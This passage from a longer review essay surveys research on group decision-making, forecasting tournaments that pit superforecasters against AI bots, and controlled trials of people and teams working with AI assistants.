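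The groups that exchanged more messages took longer and scored no higher, which fits the theory that communicating takes time and effort. Groups whose members alternated moves finished faster than groups in which each person made many moves in a row, but their solutions were no better. The researchers did not control how much anyone talked or took turns, so groups that were struggling may have talked more because they had more to discuss.

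### Facts that only one person knows

Everyone in the room experiment could see all the students and all the rules. In a real organization, an engineer and a nurse know different things, and the group has to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenters divide the facts among the members so that the best option looks inferior to each of them and is clearly best only when they share their facts.

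Suppose three officials must choose between two suppliers of vaccine refrigerators. Supplier A has two advantages, and all three officials know both. Supplier B has three advantages, but each official knows a different one. So each official knows two reasons to choose A and one to choose B. If they vote before discussing what they know, A wins unanimously, although B is the better choice.

Discussion may not solve the problem, because shared facts are more likely to come up. If each official has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a particular advantage of A will come up 78 percent of the time, because all three officials know it. Only one official knows each advantage of B, so the chance that all three of B's advantages come up is about 6 percent. The officials will mostly tell one another what they already know, which will feel like agreement.

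Experiments support this. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought out more of the facts held by only one member made better decisions. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference, so software would have to change what people say, not just move the meeting online. In the example, suppose a form asked the officials to list everything they knew before the discussion began, and this raised the chance of mentioning each fact from 40 to 90 percent. All three of B's advantages would then come up 73 percent of the time.

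### Changing the rules, and letting software run the discussion

Woolley and colleagues suggested in 2010 that a group's intelligence should be easier to raise than a person's, and wondered whether better electronic tools could do it. Some changes need no electronics. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, 2014), 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Groups that had learned the rule "identify the best" through an analogy beat their best member by an average of 3.1 points. Groups that chose their own way of deciding fell short of their best member by 1.4 or 2.5 points, depending on the condition. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change so easy to make, but results varied so much that many groups with the rule must still have done worse than their best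 member. Stating a rule outright worked less well than conveying it by analogy.

An organization can also shape how people talk by settling who is in charge. *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 146 teams to a stable hierarchy, an unstable one or no particular hierarchy. Teams with a stable hierarchy spoke more cooperatively and in better sync, while the others interrupted one another more. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between c and equal speaking turns.

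Software can help groups hold conversations that would otherwise be impractical because of their size. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, tested a system that splits a large group into small chat rooms and uses AI programs to carry ideas between them. Groups of about 35 people answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly on a visual reasoning test, compared with about 46 percent for people who took it alone. A simple vote among 35 people can also beat the average person by a wide margin, so only part of the gain may come from the conversation. The researchers work for the company that makes the system, and the questions had known answers.

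Other software changes who deals with whom. Hemmatian and colleagues cite an experiment by McKee and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI "social planner" to recommend making or breaking links between people in a network of 16. The participants played a game for real money in which they could pay to benefit their neighbors. With the planner, an average of 77.7 percent were cooperating at the end, compared with 42.8 percent in networks that never changed. The planner moved people who refused to cooperate into small, highly cooperative neighborhoods rather than isolating them. This is an unusually large effect on people's willingness to contribute, which solving many public problems depends on. However, a government could not rearrange its citizens' or allies' relationships so freely.

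Help for individuals can also harm the group. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles toward each other on the same road and had to work out who would give way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. But when the vehicles could steer themselves to avoid a collision, drivers did not develop the habit of taking turns and rarely used the chance to communicate. They still did not take turns after the researchers switched the steering assistance off.

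## Forecasting tournaments: people, machines and both together

Most of the groups in those laboratories worked on puzzles whose answers the researchers already knew. In forecasting tournaments, participants predict real events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June, and the organizers score the predictions later. These tournaments owe much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean. Tetlock then collected experts' predictions for about two decades and found that many of the experts did little better than chance.

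### Scoring a forecast

Most of these studies use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of a measles outbreak scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the outbreak happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

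Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening can expect an average score of 0.16 by forecasting 80 percent, 0.20 by forecasting 100 percent, and 0.25 by forecasting 50 percent.

Studies report these scores on different scales, so readers need to check the scale before comparing them. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't." This doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a constant answer of 50 percent earns 0.5. Others multiply by 100. The same forecaster could therefore score 0.15 in one study, 0.30 in a second and 15 in a third. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can be compared directly only when they answer the same ones.

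### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

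Some volunteers read about an hour's worth of training advice, such as to start from how often similar events have happened before. This made them roughly 10 percent more accurate over the whole year.

Working in teams helped more. Volunteers placed in online teams, where they could share articles and question one another's reasoning, were on average 23 percent more accurate than those who worked alone. Unlike most laboratory groups, the volunteers kept forecasting for months and got regular scores, which may be why discussion helped them even though it often makes groups less accurate.

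After each year, the project also put its top 2 percent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. Their accuracy improved by about 50 percent in their first year on these teams, and about 70 percent of them kept their status from one year to the next. If they had mostly been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average. Part of the improvement must have come from having better teammates, so the gains from selection and teamwork overlap and can't simply be added.

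Finally, the statisticians combined the forecasts. They gave more weight to people with better records and to recently updated forecasts, and then made the result more extreme.

### Why a crowd's average is too timid

If a group's average probability is p, extremizing replaces it with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is a number above 1. With a = 2.5, an average of 0.70 becomes about 0.89, and an average of 0.30 becomes about 0.11. An average of 0.50 doesn't move.

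A forecast of 89 percent can be reasonable even if nobody in the group believes it, because each person usually knows only part of what the group knows and is sensibly cautious for that reason. Suppose an event starts out at even odds, and two people each find a different, independent clue that would justify 70 percent on its own, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 percent. With three such clues, the probability is about 93 percent. But the average of the individual forecasts stays at 70 percent however many clues there are. Setting a to 2.5 treats the group as if it had between two and three independent clues.

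A second reason is that probabilities can't go above 100 percent or below 0, so when people misjudge a near-certain event, most of their errors have to be toward 50 percent. Averaging their forecasts then leaves the group less confident than it should be.

Extremizing makes forecasts worse if everyone relies on the same evidence. If ten people have all read one article that justifies 70 percent, 70 percent is the right answer. Raising it to 89 percent would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.25, no better than always saying 50 percent. The same would happen if the ten had all asked the same AI model. A group that adopts AI assistants would therefore have to recalculate how far to extremize, using forecasts its members made with the assistants.

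Another way to get a bolder average is to average the forecasters' log-odds instead of their probabilities, as Douven (2026) describes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. For forecasts of 50 and 90 percent, the ordinary average is 70 percent and the log-odds average is 75 percent.

### Markets, polls and machine models

A prediction market is another way to combine judgments. People trade a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents works as a forecast of about 70 percent. Traders who think they know better have a reason to bet more, so their views count for more in the price. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities without betting, and a statistician has to decide how much weight to give each person's forecast.

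The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to prediction markets or polls and compared their accuracy on 261 questions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters and recalibrated the average. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

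Tetlock and Gardner give a similar ranking. Ordinary teams beat a simple average of the crowd by about 10 percent, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. The traders competed for rank rather than large sums, so a big market with real money might be harder to beat.

A much larger study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined crowd forecasts on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Matching event rates is a fairly easy test. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone can pass by forecasting a 30 percent chance every day, without knowing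 anything about tomorrow's weather.

IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machine models could help such crowds. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the competition compared people with time-series models, which extend past figures into the future, and tested whether people improved when they could see the models' predictions. These models were narrow tools, unlike the chatbots in most recent experiments. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports on one entrant's system, which had 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. The combination of people and models was more accurate than people without models. Skilled forecasters who saw the models' predictions also did better than those who saw only the historical data.

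*The hybrid confirmation tree* reuses a small part of the competition's data, 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 questions, to study a simple way of combining people with AI. One person and one AI system answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right about 83 percent of the time and needs the second person in only 38 percent of cases. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the procedure is right only about 87 percent of the time. With people of this ability, the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 84 percent of the time.

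### Professional forecasters against bots

General language models were poor forecasters at first. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform answering 50 percent to every question. A year later, the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though a test with only 31 questions could have missed a sizable difference. By July 2025, the best models appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but were still significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025).

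The best evidence comes from live tournaments. Tests on questions that have already resolved can overstate how well models forecast, because the models' training data may contain the answers. Douven asked 15 models about events on the play-money market Manifold. The apparent gap between frontier models and much smaller ones shrank from 35.8 percent to 8.9 percent when Douven kept only the questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

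Metaculus has run several tournaments, in a series now called FutureEval, for forecasting bots, which are AI systems that research a question and return a probability without human help. It also puts some of the questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy and clear explanations of their reasoning. It forms the bot team from the ten bots that do best on the remaining questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

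Metaculus then calculates a head-to-head score, where zero means the teams did equally well. For a question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the professionals' probability. If the professionals said 80 percent and the bots said 70, the bots score −13.4 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no," which are 30 percent for the bots and 20 percent for the professionals, and the bots score +40.5.

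| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Q2 2025 result is roughly what the bots would get if they always gave the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. For summer 2026, the figure is 0.3 percent. The early decline doesn't necessarily mean the bots got worse, because the first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions and the later ones added types that bots found harder. Metaculus also suggested that the professionals had improved with practice.

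The last two results don't prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score. That rules out a lead close to the one the professionals had a year earlier, but allows for a small advantage on either side. In Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the summer difference was even less distinguishable from chance (p = 0.935).

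People did better in the individual rankings, at least in spring, when nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. By summer only four of them did. The professionals' team barely won in spring despite these individual results, probably because its members could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each person's forecast already contained much of what the group knew, so combining the forecasts added little. The bots worked separately and gained from pooling. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

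The conditions weren't equal. In spring, the professionals had three days for each question, while bots had an hour and a half. Professionals did better on yes-or-no questions and bots on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, notes that human forecasters, including the professionals, also use language models. Metaculus's analysis of the Q2 2025 season says the professionals had access to better AI tools that could speed up their research, but doesn't name the tools. The professionals Metaculus asked said they had gained more from learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting methods.

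This makes FutureEval one of the closest existing tests of the whole proposal, at least for foresight. It compares a small, skilled, well-practiced group that has access to AI assistants with AI systems that forecast alone. The group used to win easily and now roughly ties. Metaculus didn't vary which tools the professionals used, so nobody can tell how they would have done with none, or with better ones. They also couldn't use the most obvious tool, the bots' forecasts, because Metaculus hid those from them.

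Open competitions support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these bots, considers such placings "more like exhibition results" than a strict comparison.

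### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the startup Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because many concern one-off events, which a system can't forecast just by looking up past frequencies.

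Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, so the test left out the teamwork that had made them so accurate. The institute had already acknowledged that the scores were old and that its statistical method for comparing old human forecasts with new AI ones becomes less reliable over time.

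The objection is a good one, but part of it doesn't apply to Metaculus's recent results, because its professionals forecast in 2026, on the same questions as the bots, and could confer. Before the spring and summer results appeared, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still far ahead.

The company also suspected that some AI systems mainly copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices to predict US interest-rate decisions and only matched the market. Superforecasters had done better. Before a rate cut in September 2025, for example, they held at 100 percent while the market was in the low 90s, a small edge on an event that most people already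 expected.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined the copying question in much more detail in *The Copier Line*, which compares 527 entrants with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Among so many entrants a few will look good by luck, and after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, none demonstrably beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each did significantly better than the market when Dominus tested it alone, and Dominus defends these separate tests because other people had singled out both entrants beforehand. Both most likely add a little information beyond the market price, though the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

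Dominus also calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the price it had seen as its forecast. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, that score is about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had copied it. Those models had no access to news, so a well-equipped bot would lose less without the price. The superforecasters also saw and used the prices.

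Market prices combine the judgments of many traders, so a bot's high score on these questions partly reflects the traders' work. If people stopped forecasting because bots had become so good, the bots might lose one of their best sources. However, many of the traders may already be machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a startup founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this become public because they are successes, so they are weaker evidence than a tournament that also counts the failures.

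The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. Good Judgment warned that repeating the old design would only produce another set of forecasts that would go out of date, and called for a continuing competition in which people could discuss and update their forecasts.

### People and machines together

A tie between people and bots leaves open what they could do together, and the experiments on this disagree.

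In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the largest of the trials with AI assistants, Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions. Some used one of two assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers designed one of the two assistants to follow good forecasting practice and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. Both helped by similar amounts, raising accuracy by 24 to 28 percent according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. So people may have benefited less from the quality of the advice than from the facts it contained, or from having to think the question through again.

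This is good evidence that the assistant improved people's forecasts, even though it wasn't a strong forecaster. But the comparison with the control group doesn't show whether these people did better than the best available AI system would have done alone.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) made that comparison in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and asked people and AI models which would raise more. The models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The people were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the final results. The people's rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79 percent of the pairs correctly, compared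 with roughly 60 percent for the best person.

Combining the best model's ranking with the best person's gave 0.67, which was worse than the model's ranking alone. Adding a much less accurate ranking can easily do this. But the researchers only combined finished rankings, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people might have done better by questioning the model and correcting its mistakes.

Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist, tested that kind of exchange in a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026). Ming recruited people in Berkeley and put them in teams of three to forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI and fourteen had access to a language model. Everyone gave an individual forecast. Ming scored the forecasts on a Brier scale from 0 to 100, on which always answering 50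 percent scores 25.

People alone scored 14.7 and the models alone averaged 5.5, where lower is better. Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three styles. Nine "cyborgs," who went back and forth with the model and challenged its reasoning, scored 3.8, better than any of the four models. Another 24 mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 10.4. The remaining nine used the model to confirm a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, far worse than people without AI.

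The result for the nine cyborgs is the most encouraging in this literature for supporters of tools, but it is very fragile. Ming grouped people after the fact, according to how they had worked. The cyborgs also scored higher for curiosity, humility and reasoning, so these traits may explain their success better than how they used the model. Ming excluded one participant for having a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares and must reflect an error somewhere in the data. The scores of people without AI also varied surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, even though each team answered just ten questions drawn at random. Ming presents the study as preliminary and is preparing a replication.

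All 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people alone and far worse than the 5.5 for the models. A ministry that gave everyone an AI assistant would get roughly this average, unless it could train or select people to work as the nine did.

Ming also tried to change how people worked by giving another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. The share of cyborgs rose from 21 to 30 percent, but people who would otherwise have copied the answer did only as well as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

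### A bot as one of the group's tools

A forecasting bot can itself be a tool. It may spend half an hour searching the web and choosing its own steps, but it then gives a probability to people who can question it, combine it with their own forecasts or ignore it. Under Karnofsky's definition, the bot is a tool as long as someone else decides what to do with the forecast. Whether Aguirre would call it a tool depends more on the underlying model, and the best bots run on very capable general models.

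The bots' success weakens the case for unaided people much more than the case for people with AI tools, because a group that needs good forecasts can use the bots it would otherwise compete against.

Combining people and bots is also promising when they are equally accurate. The Diversity Prediction Theorem implies that if the two have the same Brier score, the average of their forecasts can't do worse than either, and does better whenever they disagree. Suppose both score 0.10 and their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on every question. The average then scores 0.09. If they differ by only 4 points, the gain is 0.0004, too small to justify the effort. In the spring FutureEval results, the professionals won 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which suggests that the two sides' forecasts did differ.

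This advantage may be brief, because people will find it harder to improve the combined forecast once the bots are clearly better. De Neufville already thinks the question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

Bots are also faster and cost less. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of bot makers in which the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question. A ministry that wants a new forecast for every district each morning will have to use machines for most of them. People would then choose the questions, look for information the machines lack, and check a sample of the answers.

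Not all of those machines need to be general models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a review by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), finds no established evidence that language models forecast numerical series more accurately than specialized models do. It cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models help more when the important evidence is in the news or an outbreak report and hasn't yet reached the statistics. A group forecasting the weekly number of measles cases might do quite well with a narrow statistical model and information gathered by phone.

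### Questions that tournaments rarely ask

Tournaments need questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and typical ones were about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver or what gasoline would cost. Many ForecastBench questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone answers. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent.

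A government facing an epidemic more often needs a conditional forecast, such as how many people will fall ill if schools close. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was improving at conditional questions but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

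Even a good conditional forecast may not tell an official what a decision would change. Officials tend to close schools where an outbreak is already bad, so a forecaster could correctly predict more illness in places that close them, although closing them reduces it. A market can't show the effect of a closure, because it pays out on what happened and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Alexander suggests that an AI system could forecast every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people. No study has yet shown how well this works. To get a first answer, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

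Long-range forecasts are difficult to study because nobody can score a twenty-year forecast until twenty years have passed, and by then the system that made it will be obsolete. Skill at forecasting five months ahead may carry over to longer periods, but the tournaments provide little evidence either way.

De Neufville points out that decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. A health minister who hears that an outbreak has a 30 percent chance of spreading also needs to know whether the weak point is vaccine supply or parents' trust in the vaccine. Tournament scores don't measure the quality of these explanations.

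Unprecedented events are harder still to forecast, because there are few similar cases to start from. AI progress is the best-documented example. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, so averaging their forecasts can't correct the error.

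## Controlled trials: people and teams given AI help

The forecasting experiments gave mixed results on whether people can improve on a good model, and forecasting is only one kind of work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on many other tasks. According to MIT Sloan's summary of its results, *Humans and AI* (2024), people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

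The researchers measured synergy with Hedges' g. This is the combination's average score minus the better party's average score alone, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. The overall estimate was −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. Suppose an AI system alone averages 80 points on a test of reading X-rays, and the standard deviation is 10 points. With a g of −0.23, doctors using the system would average 77.7.

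This benchmark is slightly unfair to the combinations, because researchers use the experiment's own scores to decide which side is better. If people and AI are equally good, the combination is compared with whichever scored higher by chance. A hospital, by contrast, has to choose between people and AI in advance. The bias should be small where one side was far ahead.

Combinations of people and AI tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

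Results also depended on the kind of task. On decisions, such as spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand or diagnosing patients, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better on creative tasks, such as summarizing posts or producing text and images, where MIT Sloan reports that they often beat both people and AI. The researchers suggest that creative work mixes insight, which people supply, with repetitive work that AI does well. Someone editing a draft can also keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones, whereas someone given a yes-or-no recommendation can only accept or overrule it. But most of the 370 results came from decisions, so the finding about creative work is much less certain.

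All the experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so most of the AI systems must have been specialized programs that did jobs like screening baggage or predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. The meta-analysis is therefore more informative about narrow tools than the later trials are, but the systems it covers are now very old.

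### Experiments that gave people a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the design of these experiments made the average look worse than it should. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants usually had no opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, people came for one session, worked through about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where people saw the correct answer afterward.

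Estimated synergy was −0.17 without feedback (95 percent credible interval −0.37 to 0.00) and 0.12 with feedback (−0.28 to 0.34). The evidence for a difference was weak. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that feedback matters should raise that to about 70 percent.

The difference was clearer when the AI explained its answers. With explanations, synergy was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it. The same person should end up about 95 percent sure that feedback matters in this case. A plausible reason is that a fluent explanation makes bad advice more convincing unless people have seen the system fluently explain wrong answers. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

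The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* publicized the re-analysis in October 2026 and called the earlier verdict overly pessimistic. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Nearly half of the 98 results with feedback come from a single study of image classification. The estimate for feedback combined with explanations rests on 24 results from at most five papers, and its credible interval includes zero.

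Learning may also just bring people up to the AI's level, so that they stop making the combined result worse but don't improve on the AI alone. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to agree with a better AI system when they had informative signals.

Some jobs provide much better feedback than others. A doctor who reads scans may get biopsy results within days, while a minister who closes schools may wait months to see a single outcome.

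The re-analysis also shows that the average effect poorly predicts the effect in any particular case. In Berger and colleagues' main model, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve centered on the average of −0.23, about four in ten are positive. A government would therefore have to test its own analysts to know whether they improve on a particular AI system.

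### Checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to the proposal, in which small teams of experts did a real and difficult job with or without a general AI assistant. At seven events in 2024, the organizers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science article with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion still holds when the method changes.

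Some teams worked without AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the code or the data. They had to upload the files to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| Average result | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
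| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported running two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

AI assistance didn't measurably improve any of these outcomes. Reproduction had little room to improve, since 94 percent of the teams without AI already succeeded. Finding errors had plenty, since teams missed 85 percent of the known errors on average, yet teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as those without. This difference was clearly significant after the researchers adjusted for each team's skills and event (p = 0.006), but only barely so without the adjustment (p = 0.049). Much of the difference came from human-only teams that used the statistics package Stata. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

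In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but on average these teams took slightly longer to reproduce the results than teams without it. They had used it for small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files. Members of AI-led teams described overconfident answers, made-up reasoning and long rounds of debugging.

The 37 percent is the score of people who could see the problem only through a chatbot, not of AI working alone. An autonomous agent can open the files and run the code itself, and Brodeur and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound on what AI could do. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were at least two years out of date by late 2026. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is also dated, but it still shows that experts can have an AI assistant, an hour's training in how to use it and a full working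 day, and gain no measurable benefit from the assistant.

### Doctors, product developers and word games

Combining people with AI worked better in other trials. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written medical cases for which doctors had already submitted more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. They asked five language models of the GPT-4 generation to diagnose the same cases, then merged the lists by a fixed rule. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors or models, and more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The models together outperformed most individual doctors, but when they missed the correct diagnosis, a doctor had often listed it.

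The doctors in this study never saw the models' answers, so the models couldn't mislead them. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when someone combines independent human and AI judgments statistically, as in some of the forecasting studies. It is much less reliable when a person gets advice and makes the final decision. A health system could have the doctor and the model each record a diagnosis before either sees the other's, but this works only where a rule can merge the answers. The study's cases were also tidy written summaries, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a symptom, and someone has to decide which questions to ask.

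In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can replace a colleague. Almost 800 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Expert judges rated the ideas. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI about 0.37, and pairs with AI about 0.39.

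This is clear evidence of augmentation on work the company actually does. But the result is a problem for a proposal that relies on groups, because once people had the assistant, adding a partner hardly raised the average quality. Pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas, which may matter more than the average to a company that will develop only a few. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it can't show synergy. It took place in 2024, with an assistant about as old as the ones Brodeur and colleagues used.

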